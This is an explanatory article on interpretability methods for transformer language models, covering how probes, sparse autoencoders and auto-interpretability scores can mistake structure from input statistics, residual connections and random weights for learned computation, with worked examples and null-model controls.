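# Telling Input Statistics from Learned Computation in Neural Network Activations

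## What does it mean to say that structure in activations was learned?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In a language model, researchers often study activations. An activation is the vector of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that the network produces at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of one). People can't interpret these vectors by eye, so researchers collect many of them and look for structure, such as a direction that tracks a concept, a cluster, a curve, or a unit that is active for one kind of text. They commonly attribute this structure to training and conclude that the network has learned to represent what the structure tracks.

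Structure in activations is not always learned. Text has plenty of regularity before a network processes it, and a network with random weights preserves much of that regularity in its activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found patches of the salmon's brain that predicted emotional situations. The equivalent in interpretability is to run a full analysis on a system that cannot contain the mechanism in question and still get an explanation.

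### How a transformer turns text into activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The network then looks up each token's embedding, which is that token's row of numbers in a table. The lookup ignores context, so "May" has the same embedding in "we met in May" as in "May I come in?"

The layers come next, and each has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. Every position produces a query vector and a key vector, and it receives more content from positions whose keys better match its query. In models that predict the next token, a position can receive content only from itself and earlier positions. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting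 negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

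where $h_0$ is the embedding and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. The term $h_0$ never goes away. At layer 10 the token's embedding is still one of the summands, so a classifier can often still tell which word stands at that position, unless the layers have cancelled the embedding or swamped it.

The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights. Before training, developers set them to random numbers, which is called random initialisation. Training then runs a large amount of text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token better. A randomised network has the same architecture, with some or all of its weights random. It predicts very badly, but it still produces activations at every layer that researchers can analyse.

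### Probes, sparse autoencoders and explanation scores

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a layer's activations. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are the trained parameters, and $g$ is a fixed function that turns the weighted sum into a label or a number. If the probe does well on held-out activations, the property is decodable from that layer.

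A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $b$ a constant offset, and $f_i(x)$ the strength with which unit $i$, called a latent, fires on this activation. For almost all latents that strength is zero, because the training of the autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises firing. The motive is the hypothesis of superposition, on which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and gets away with it because few features are present at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations.

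Thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers use a language model to write an explanation of each latent from passages on which it fires. A model then predicts, from the explanation alone, where the latent will fire in new text. The auto-interpretability score measures how good those predictions are. Bricken and colleagues correlated predicted with actual firing over 540 tokens per latent. In "fuzzing", a version that takes less compute, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and must pick out the passages in which the latent fired on the marked tokens.

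All of these instruments take in activations, or activations and text, but no information about how the activations arose. A high score therefore shows that a latent fires on something nameable, which may be a property of the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, got similar scores from trained and randomised networks in many settings. The same doubt applies to the dictionary itself, since Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, scored autoencoders with randomly fixed parts at 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

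### Three sources of structure

Structure in activations can come from the input. In English text, "Christmas" very often follows "Merry". Any faithful record of the text, whether a photocopy or a table of activations, will show this pattern without any learning. Regularities of this kind are called input statistics. They include how often tokens occur, which sequences of $n$ tokens recur (n-grams), which words occur together, how long the texts are, and where in a text each token appears.

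Structure can also come from the architecture. In a transformer where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the first token's activation draws on one token and the hundredth's on a hundred, whatever the tokens are. The designers also built in the residual stream, which carries the embedding through the layers.

The remaining source of structure is training. The input "The capital of France is" does not contain the word "Paris". A network with random weights would favour "Paris" over an unrelated word like "teaspoon" only by chance. If a trained network favours "Paris", training put that preference into its weights.

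A trained network has structure from all of these at once, in the same vectors. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network also computes something, since it preserves and may even sharpen sparse structure in its input, and an autoencoder that picks this up could be describing the network quite faithfully. A network can therefore compute something it did not learn. Learned computation means processing that the layers do because of training, beyond what the input and the architecture supply.

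### Decodable, computed, used

Researchers who report a finding in activations tend to conflate three claims: that a property can be decoded from the activations, that the layers compute it, and that the network uses it.

Decodability is the weakest sense of "learned". As a claim about information it is close to empty, because a layer is a function of what came before it and cannot add information about the input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on linear probes, illustrates this with a photograph of the savannah. Whether the photograph contains a lion is one bit of information, which is already in the pixels, and deeper layers make it easier for a linear classifier to find. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that neuroscientists call the corresponding mistake "decoding from the retina", because an unlimited decoder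 could identify objects from the retina's signals even though the retina does not recognise objects. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which at least measure how accessible a property is. In a transformer, the argument that layers cannot add information holds only for the activations of the whole text together, since attention can bring information to a single position from other positions.

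A property that is accessible in the activations was not necessarily computed by the layers. The layers compute a property if their trained weights make it more readable than the input and architecture alone would. A probe's accuracy on the trained network is only one side of that comparison. *Dead Salmons* lists confusing accessibility with computation among its basic failure modes, as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity claimed.

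A network uses a property if changing the part of the activation that encodes it changes what the network does next in a way that fits the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a property can be highly decodable without being used. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and for some encoders they kept only training sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense, tested on separate sentences of mixed tense, still reached 82.8% on one such encoder. It reached 82.9% on an encoder of the same design trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data, and guessing gives 50%. Barez and colleagues accordingly put "the model uses P" on their list of claims that probing results cannot support. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical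 account, is somewhat more generous. It separates carrying information from carrying it in a form the system could exploit, and takes a successful probe as a test of both. Even on that account, a successful probe does not show that the system actually exploits the information.

Showing that a model uses a structure in its activations requires intervening on that structure. Bricken and colleagues found an autoencoder latent that fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That pattern alone could reflect only the data. But when they set the latent to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse, and when they fixed latents at high values, the model wrote matching text. The autoencoder was not trained on these effects, so they count as evidence about the model.

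A network can use structure that none of its layers computed, so the claim about use does not imply both of the other claims. For example, a network may well use the fact that a token is "March" to predict that a number comes next, even though the embedding supplied that fact and no layer computed it.

### Trained embeddings are a borderline case

Embeddings are weights set by training, like the model's other weights. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, which can look like knowledge. But the model looks up each token's embedding separately, before any layer runs. Does structure that comes from the embeddings count as learned?

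*Dead Salmons* tested linear probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. On the embeddings alone, the probes reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45, accounting for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. When all the layers were randomised but the trained embeddings were kept, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the randomised ones at first, but clearly better towards the end. A good part of the "map" that a probe finds deep in this model was therefore already in the embeddings.

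Ravichander and colleagues found the same for tense. Their simplest encoder, which adds up the embeddings of a sentence's words, scored 83.7% when it started from embeddings pretrained on other text and 60.1% when it started from random ones. Much of what earlier work had credited to the sentence task came from pretraining the word embeddings.

I think whether a structure was learned and whether the layers learned to compute it are separate questions. Geography in the embeddings is learned, because a network with random embeddings would not have it, but it is not computation that the layers learned. Which question matters depends on the claim. A researcher who says only that a structure "is absent from a random network" has not said whether that network's embeddings were random too.

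### A month-name detector in layer 10

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on the residual stream at layer 10 to detect tokens that name a month. On a test set in which half the tokens are month names, the probe is right 98% of the time. (The test set is balanced because month names are so rare in ordinary text that always answering "no" would score higher.) Several explanations fit this result besides the natural one, that the network has a concept of months, and each predicts different results in further tests.

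| Account of the 98% | What further tests would show |
|---|---|
| The probe has memorised a dozen tokens, whose embeddings the residual stream carries upwards | It fails on months left out of its training, and does almost as well at learning arbitrary labels for words |
| Trained embeddings of month names resemble one another | It succeeds on left-out months, but equally well at layer 0 and after randomised layers that keep the trained embeddings |
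| Attention has mixed in neighbouring tokens such as "14" or "last" | It raises false alarms on "room 14", and a classifier that sees only the neighbouring words scores about as well |
| The layers work out from context whether the word names a month | It tells the month "May" from other uses of "May", and does so better than the same probe on randomised networks |
| The network uses the result | Removing the probe's direction makes the network worse at predicting the day or year that follows |

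The arbitrary labels in the top row are a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so only a probe that memorises words can do well. Probes can do this easily. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case in which probes at one layer reached 97.5% accuracy on a real linguistic task and 91.9% on its control. The two tasks differed more clearly in the length of the description a probe needed to reach that accuracy, which was 85 kilobits for the linguistic task and 470 for the control.

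Most month names don't help tell the accounts apart, because the word alone is enough to identify a month. "October" nearly always means the month, so a list of twelve words would do about as well as the probe. Such a list is an input-only baseline, a predictor that uses the text but not the activations. The informative cases are the ambiguous names, "May", "March" and "August". At layer 0 a probe has only the embedding, which is identical for the month "May" and the "May" of "May I come in?", so on a balanced set of the two it can do no better than chance. If a probe at layer 10 gets them right, something between the two layers separated the two uses.

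Attention with random weights also blends earlier tokens into each position, so a probe on an untrained network might pick out a trace of "in" before "May" and do better than chance. Comparison with layer 0 is therefore not enough to show that structure was learned. The researcher also needs a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism under study and goes through the same analysis. Here that would be the same transformer with its embeddings kept and its layers randomised. If probes did clearly better on the trained model than on this one for the ambiguous words, that would be evidence of learned computation. The researcher can also residualise the activations, which means subtracting from each one the part that token identity predicts, and test whether a probe on the remainder can still distinguish the uses of "May".

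Even then, showing that the network uses this information takes a separate experiment. A researcher can delete the probe's direction from the activations, or copy the component along that direction from a sentence about the month into one where "May" opens a question, and check whether the next-token predictions change. Barez and colleagues warn that neither result is conclusive. If the predictions don't change, the network may hold the same information elsewhere; if they get much worse, the deletion may have damaged something besides the representation of months.

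## How do token identity, word similarity and sparse structure survive random layers?

In the month-name example, a transformer with random layers could carry a trace of "in" to the position of "May" because its layers mostly add vectors and multiply them by matrices. Both operations preserve much of their input's structure, even when the matrices are random. The nonlinear steps distort that structure, but the distortion is largely predictable from theory.

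### The embedding stays in the sum

The skip connection, or residual connection, carries the embedding up the residual stream. In a network with random weights, the layers add vectors whose directions are unrelated to the embedding. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, measures this. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two unrelated vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of zero, which is 0.036 for $d = 768$.

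Suppose a network has 12 layers and each layer adds two vectors, each with a tenth of the embedding's squared length. The added vectors are almost perpendicular to the embedding and to one another, so the final vector's squared length is about $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$ times the embedding's. Its cosine with the embedding is therefore $1/\sqrt{3.4} \approx 0.54$, about fifteen times what chance would give. Even if every added vector were as long as the embedding, the cosine would be 0.2. Anyone with the embedding table could identify the token by finding the closest row. In BERT and other designs that rescale the running vector after each addition, later additions weigh more and the embedding fades faster.

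### Random matrices and random ReLU layers

The vectors that the layers add also carry structure from the input. Take a matrix $W$ with $N$ rows whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance $1/N$. The dot product of $Wx$ and $Wy$ is a sum of $N$ independent terms, each with mean $\langle x, y\rangle / N$, so the sum lands close to $\langle x, y\rangle$. Lengths and angles therefore come through nearly intact. This is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, state for a random linear layer: the cosine changes by less than $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

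$$N > \frac{c \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

for some constant $c$. With 1,000 output dimensions, two perpendicular unit vectors typically keep a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Because $\delta$ enters only through a logarithm, a whole vocabulary costs little more than a single pair. Among the 1.25 billion pairs in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the worst-affected pair would move by roughly 0.2.

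An MLP also has a nonlinear step. For the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, Cho and Saul worked out the effect in 2009. If two inputs have cosine $\rho$, the outputs of a wide random ReLU layer have a cosine close to

$$\kappa(\rho) = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + (\pi - \arccos\rho)\,\rho}{\pi}.$$

The function always increases with $\rho$, so pairs that were more similar going in are more similar coming out. Applying it repeatedly gives the cosines for a stack of random ReLU layers without skip connections:

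| Cosine of the inputs | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Random layers preserve the order of similarities between inputs, but the differences shrink with depth, and in the limit the outputs for all inputs point in the same direction. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (2016) showed that this happens in very deep fully connected networks with any nonlinear activation function. In a narrow layer, random error can also hide the small differences that remain. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) found that output cosines varied more in a layer of 100 neurons than in one of 200.

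The skip connection slows the loss of structure. If a random MLP adds a vector whose squared length is $\beta^2$ times that of the residual stream, two tokens with cosine $\rho$ end up at about $(\rho + \beta^2\kappa(\rho))/(1+\beta^2)$. For $\beta^2 = 0.1$, a cosine of 0 becomes 0.03 and a cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.51. So if the embeddings place "cat" near "dog" and far from "invoice", the activations at layer 10 will too, even if all ten layers are random. If the embeddings are also random, they are nearly perpendicular to one another, so token identity survives but there is no word similarity to preserve.

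Do random layers go further and pull similar things together? Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, claimed that they do. According to their distance theorem, a random ReLU layer shrinks the distance between two points more when the angle between them is small, so an untrained network would already gather members of a class. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found a sign error in the derivation. The corrected result is

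$$\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Wy)\|^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\|x-y\|^2 - \|x\|\,\|y\|\,\psi, \qquad \psi = \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $y$. Two nearby unit vectors keep about half of their squared distance, perpendicular ones about a third and opposite ones a quarter. Distant pairs shrink more, which is the reverse of what a classifier needs. A random ReLU layer therefore keeps neighbours close, but it doesn't explain categories that become tighter relative to the gaps between them.

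The companion theorem about angles was right, and it agrees with the formula for $\kappa$. Giryes and colleagues also checked it on a trained 19-layer image network, using 30,000 pairs of images. The theory of random layers predicts that small angles shrink to about 0.66 of their original size after 8 layers and 0.44 after 16, and the measured ratios were centred very close to these values. The overall geometry of a trained network can therefore look much like that of an untrained one.

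The formula suits transformers because their MLPs are fully connected at each position, but it doesn't apply to every architecture. Nachum and colleagues passed pairs of natural images through a random convolutional ReLU layer and found the cosine similarity within each pair almost unchanged, which they attribute to the large uniform patches in such images.

### Random attention produces a bag of words

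In attention, a function called softmax turns the scores for how well queries match keys into positive weights that sum to 1. In an untrained network the scores have no systematic connection with meaning. If the random weights are small enough to keep the scores close together, position $t$ gives roughly equal weight to itself and every earlier token, and its attention output is approximately

$$a_t \approx V \cdot \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s,$$

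where $x_s$ is the vector at position $s$ and $V$ is a random matrix. This is a bag of words, a record of which words have occurred and how often, but not in what order. Leaving aside any signal for position, the last tokens of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same attention output.

A single earlier word becomes harder for a probe to pick out of that average as the text gets longer. If the embeddings are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the word contributes a component of size $1/t$ along its own direction, while the other words contribute random noise of about $1/\sqrt{td}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore roughly $\sqrt{d/t}$. For $d = 768$, that is about 6 after 20 tokens and only a little over 1 after 500. Shared meaning fades less. If a passage about cooking contains many words whose trained embeddings point in similar directions, averaging doesn't shrink their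 common component. A network with trained embeddings and random layers can therefore hold a usable signal for the topic of a text.

The random MLP that follows mixes this average with the current token nonlinearly, which makes certain combinations, such as "May" after "in", easier for a linear probe to read. More generally, according to *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, a linear readout of a random network's representation can approximate a whole family of nonlinear functions. A linear probe can therefore do better on a random layer than on the raw input, even though the network has learned nothing.

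Repeated averaging also erases differences between positions. The end point, where every token in a text has the same vector, is called rank collapse. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens through networks with four attention patterns, including the causal one that language models use. In attention-only networks, the tokens converged exponentially fast under every pattern. Longer texts make the collapse worse, since *Mind the Gap* (2024) traced a form of it to context length, independently of depth.

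Full transformers with random weights may or may not collapse, depending on the scale of those weights and the strength of the skip connections, so two randomised networks can differ a good deal in what they preserve. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) analysed how the correlation between different tokens of a text changes through a random transformer, and *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) recounts that this correlation was close to 1 after just 12 layers. The latter paper's remedy is to scale down what each block adds to the stream. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) fed a sequence from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, through a randomly initialised BERT and varied the strength of the skip connection around attention. With a strong enough connection the tokens stayed distinct, and the measured cosines closely followed the theory. The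 paper's other failure mode, entropy collapse, occurs when attention concentrates on very few tokens, in which case the output is no longer a bag of words.

### A sparse code passes through a matrix

Under superposition, an activation has the form

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $z$ lists how strongly each feature is present and is zero almost everywhere, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. Multiplying by a random matrix gives

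$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon.$$

Multiplying by $W$ leaves the list $z$ unchanged but changes the dictionary from $D$ to $WD$. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the columns of $WD$ have nearly the same lengths and angles as those of $D$, as long as $W$ doesn't map them into too few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder that can recover $z$ from $x$ should then do about as well on $Wx$. The same holds with a skip connection, because $x + Wx$ has the dictionary $(I+W)D$ and the same $z$. Averaging by attention can reduce sparsity. The average of 20 tokens is still a combination of columns of $D$, but if each token has 5 active features, the average may have up to 100.

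Token identity is the simplest sparse code. An embedding is one column of a table with tens of thousands of columns and a few hundred or thousand dimensions, so $z$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Even a table of random numbers has far more "features" than dimensions. The code also stays sparse after a nonlinearity, because any function $f$ that acts on each position separately turns the column $d_i$ into $f(d_i)$, and the outputs are again columns of a table. An autoencoder trained on these outputs can give each frequent token its own latent, and a language model can easily explain a latent that fires on one word.

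The trouble starts when several features are present at once, since in general $f(d_1 + d_2)$ is not $f(d_1) + f(d_2)$. For a random ReLU layer the damage is smaller than one might expect. Every number $a$ satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}|a|$, so, ignoring the error term,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) = \tfrac{1}{2}(WD)\,z + \tfrac{1}{2}|Wx|.$$

The first term is a faithful copy of the sparse code. In a wide Gaussian layer, it holds half of the output's squared length, and the second term, which is nearly perpendicular to it, holds the other half. A constant vector in the second term accounts for about 0.32 of the total. This vector is the same for all inputs of a given length, so perpendicular inputs come out with a cosine of 0.32. The remaining 0.18 or so is nonlinear distortion, which matters more as layers accumulate.

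Giryes and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion without relying on the faulty distance theorem. They measured the size of a dataset by its Gaussian mean width, roughly its average extent in a random direction. For data built from $k$ active features out of $L$, each layer with $m$ outputs increases this width by a factor of at most $1 + O(\sqrt{k\log(L/k)}/\sqrt{m})$. Sparse data therefore stay low-dimensional through a wide random network. But the bound only limits the size of the set, and a set can stay small even if its points are no longer sparse sums of the original features.

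### Do random layers preserve sparse structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues offered two explanations for why trained and randomised transformers score similarly. The text may already be in superposition, which random layers preserve, or random layers may amplify sparse structure or even introduce it into data that had none. They built toy models to see whether each explanation was plausible.

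The smallest example uses only three features, so it can be plotted. They drew the features from a Lomax distribution, which is very uneven, with half the values below 1 and one in a hundred above 99. They projected the features into two dimensions with a random matrix, passed the result through a random two-layer ReLU MLP, and mapped the output back to three dimensions with an approximate inverse of the projection. A map from three numbers to two has no exact inverse, so the example shows what the output looks like but doesn't measure how much of the input survives.

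Their measurements come from a larger setup, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and an average of 5 features active per sample. Some features were much more common than others, and features tended to occur together. They trained autoencoders on 10,000 of these samples and, separately, on the outputs that a random MLP with 1,024 hidden units produced from them. As a control, they repeated everything with dense Gaussian data of the same mean and standard deviation.

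For each true feature of the inputs, Heap and colleagues found the direction in the autoencoder's dictionary with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. With enough latents and a sparsity penalty in the right range, the average came close to 1, so the autoencoders worked as intended on the inputs. The MLP's outputs have no true directions to compare against, so there they used a proxy, the share of variance an autoencoder can explain at a given level of sparsity. By this measure, the sparse inputs did much better than the Gaussian control. After the random MLP, the gap nearly closed, and the outputs looked fairly sparse for both kinds of input.

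Real word vectors gave similar results. The experiment used GloVe vectors, which Pennington, Socher and Manning trained on word co-occurrence and released in 2014. These were easier to reconstruct sparsely than their Gaussian control, but by a smaller margin than the toy data. Both the GloVe vectors and the control became easier to reconstruct sparsely after a random MLP. Heap and colleagues also list the Pythia models' embedding tables as an input, but they plot the comparison for GloVe, at 50 to 300 dimensions and with a single random seed.

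These results tend to support the second explanation, since dense Gaussian data contain no sparse features to preserve. But the proxy is weak, because an autoencoder can reconstruct data with few latents for reasons other than superposition. For instance, multiplying Gaussian data by two random matrices in succession stretches them in some directions and flattens them in others, and data that vary mostly along a few directions are easier to compress. The improvement might come more from this stretching than from any new features.

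The experiments also leave open whether the sparse code in the outputs is the same one that was in the inputs. If random layers preserve structure, the latents for the outputs should fire on the same samples as the original features, but if the layers create it, the latents should follow patterns set by the random weights. The toy setup could settle this even without true directions for the outputs, because the experimenters know which features are active in each sample and could compare that with when the latents fire. Measuring explained variance against sparsity can't distinguish the two cases. The toy networks also lack attention and skip connections, and Heap and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

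The two explanations differ in how interpretable they predict the latents will be. If random weights produced sparse structure out of noise, there would be no reason for it to line up with words. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained transformer a new random embedding at every occurrence of a token, explanations of the latents scored near chance. This control suggests that explainable latents come from consistent token embeddings, regardless of how the random layers affect sparsity.

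### Almost every transformer gives each text its own vector

So far, "survive" has meant that information is preserved approximately, in a form that a simple method can read. In a stricter sense, the whole input survives. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a transformer language model with random initial weights, two different texts produce different activations at the last token, with probability 1. The function from text to activation is therefore injective, so it loses no information about the input.

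The proof takes any two different texts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the weights. If the MLPs use a smooth activation function such as tanh or GELU, this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and weights drawn from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing in that set. One example of weights that separate the two texts is therefore enough to show that random weights separate them with probability one. If the texts differ in the last token, one can set the layers' outputs to zero so that the activation is just embedding plus position. If they first differ earlier, one can set an attention head to copy the token at that point.

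After any finite number of gradient descent steps, the probability that two texts collide is still zero. Each step is a smooth map of the weights that is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero, so it can't squash a region of positive volume onto the measure-zero set of weights where texts collide. The theorem covers step sizes between 0 and 1 and any choice of batches. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the argument to an idealised version of the Adam optimiser that leaves out gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice. Engineers can still build collisions by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

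Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions in trained models and found none among 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, in any model or layer they tested. They counted two activations as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also took the ten texts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. They also developed an algorithm that recovers a text from its activations. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation at that position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds on average. It needs the model's weights and the activations at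 every position of a layer. Recovering a text from the activation at the last position alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method for later work.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which hold 131,072 bits in total at 32 bits each. Specifying a sequence of 8,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 136,000 bits, so at that length some sequences must share an activation. The theorem's guarantee therefore fails on a real machine for long enough sequences, although a search of ordinary texts is unlikely to find two that share an activation.

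A layer can't add information about the text, and the theorem shows that, rounding aside, it almost never loses any. Anything one could work out from the text, such as its topic, its grammar or whether it contains a lie, one could also work out from the activation at its last token, given a sufficiently powerful decoder. This holds for randomised networks as well as trained ones. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still there. For claims about training, it matters more that a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned to keep the information, because random weights would have kept it too. Training can change only how easily a limited probe, with limited data and some noise, can decode it. That difference can be large. Under rank collapse, for example, the activations of a text's tokens are so similar that a limited probe may be unable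 to tell them apart, even though with probability 1 they still differ.

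## How does position show up in an untrained network?

Position affects an untrained transformer's activations in two ways. Many designs add a vector for each position, which distinguishes the positions even when the vectors are random. Language models also use causal attention, under which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Later tokens therefore average over more of the text, which makes activations depend on position even without position vectors. With neither mechanism, shuffling the words of a text would only reorder its activations.

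### Random position embeddings still work as labels

GPT-2 has a table of token embeddings and a second table with one row per position. The network adds row 7 to the embedding of whichever token comes seventh. In a randomised network these rows are random numbers, but row 7 is the same for every text. The residual stream carries it to later layers along with the token embedding, and a linear probe trained on enough texts can learn to recognise it.

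The rows of a random position table are nearly perpendicular, so position 7 is no more similar to position 8 than to position 300. The original transformer instead computed its position vectors from sines and cosines of different frequencies, which makes neighbouring positions similar without any training.

Many current language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead of adding a position vector. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their dot product depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. In principle, such a network can distinguish its fiftieth token from its hundredth only by their relations to other tokens.

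### Variance shrinkage

A language model can learn where it is in a text without being given any position signal. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest predicted text almost as well as a model with learned position embeddings. A small nonlinear probe found no position information in the model's input, but could read position from its activations within four layers. By the middle layer, the probe did about as well as on the model with position embeddings. A bidirectional model, in which tokens attend in both directions, failed to learn its task without position embeddings. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that causal attention lets a model work out how many tokens come before each one.

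Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* that a transformer can encode position without training. Their argument starts from the nearly uniform average that attention computes when its weights are random. If the vectors being averaged have independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum of $t$ of them has variance $t$ in each entry. Dividing the sum by $t$ divides its variance by $t^2$, so the average has variance $1/t$. This variance falls from 1 at the first token to 0.25 at the fourth and 0.01 at the hundredth, so $t$ can be estimated from the length of the averaged vector.

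Chi and colleagues worked this out for a GPT-style network with $d = 768$ dimensions, $H = 12$ attention heads and random weights of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.02$. Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in front of attention, first gives each input vector mean 0 and variance 1. The scaled attention scores then have variance $d^2\sigma^4/H \approx 0.008$, which is small enough for softmax to give every visible token a weight close to $1/t$. The vectors that attention averages have variance $d\sigma^2$, so their average has $d\sigma^2/t$. The output matrix multiplies that by another $d\sigma^2$, and the attention output $o_t$ has variance

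$$\mathrm{Var}(o_t) \approx \frac{d^2\sigma^4}{t} \approx \frac{0.094}{t}.$$

Position still affects the activations after layer normalisation in the next layer rescales every vector to the same length. Before that rescaling, the skip connection adds the attention output to the token's embedding, whose variance stays at $\sigma^2 = 0.0004$. With these settings, the embedding makes up about 0.4% of the combined variance at the first token, 30% at the hundredth and 68% at the 512th. Normalisation doesn't change these proportions. The frozen weights spread the attention output unevenly over the 768 entries, so the variance of each entry depends on the proportions, and therefore on position.

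Chi and colleagues froze a randomly initialised 12-layer network and fed it sequences of 512 random vectors instead of text, so there were no words to memorise. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict each vector's position. Always guessing the middle would be off by 128 positions on average. The probe did better, and its error shrank as they used more layers.

Position is harder to estimate from the variance later in the text. Even in the ideal case, the variance estimated from one vector of 768 independent entries is accurate only to within about 5%, which is an error of one position at token 20 but about 25 positions at token 500. Chi and colleagues suggest that the flattening of the variance curve explains why the probe of Haviv and colleagues was less accurate at later positions.

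If the inputs average to zero, a linear probe can't read position from the attention output alone, because that output also averages to zero at every position and only its spread changes. An MLP with random weights can turn this change in spread into a change in mean, which a linear probe can detect. If $a$ is normally distributed around zero, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of $a$.

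Real text weakens the effect because it repeats words and real embeddings are not independent. If the averaged vectors have a typical pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance is $(1 + (t-1)\rho)/t$, which levels off at $\rho$. For $\rho = 0.1$ it is 0.33 at the fourth token and 0.11 at the hundredth, so most of the drop comes early. Chi and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that all input tokens are different.

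They also trained a network without position embeddings on web text to see whether the effect persists after training. In the lowest layer, the attention weights and the falling variance still closely matched the theory. The higher layers departed from it, perhaps because the model relies more on meaning there. *LEDiT* (2025) derives a similar result for an image generator with causal attention and checks it in a trained network.

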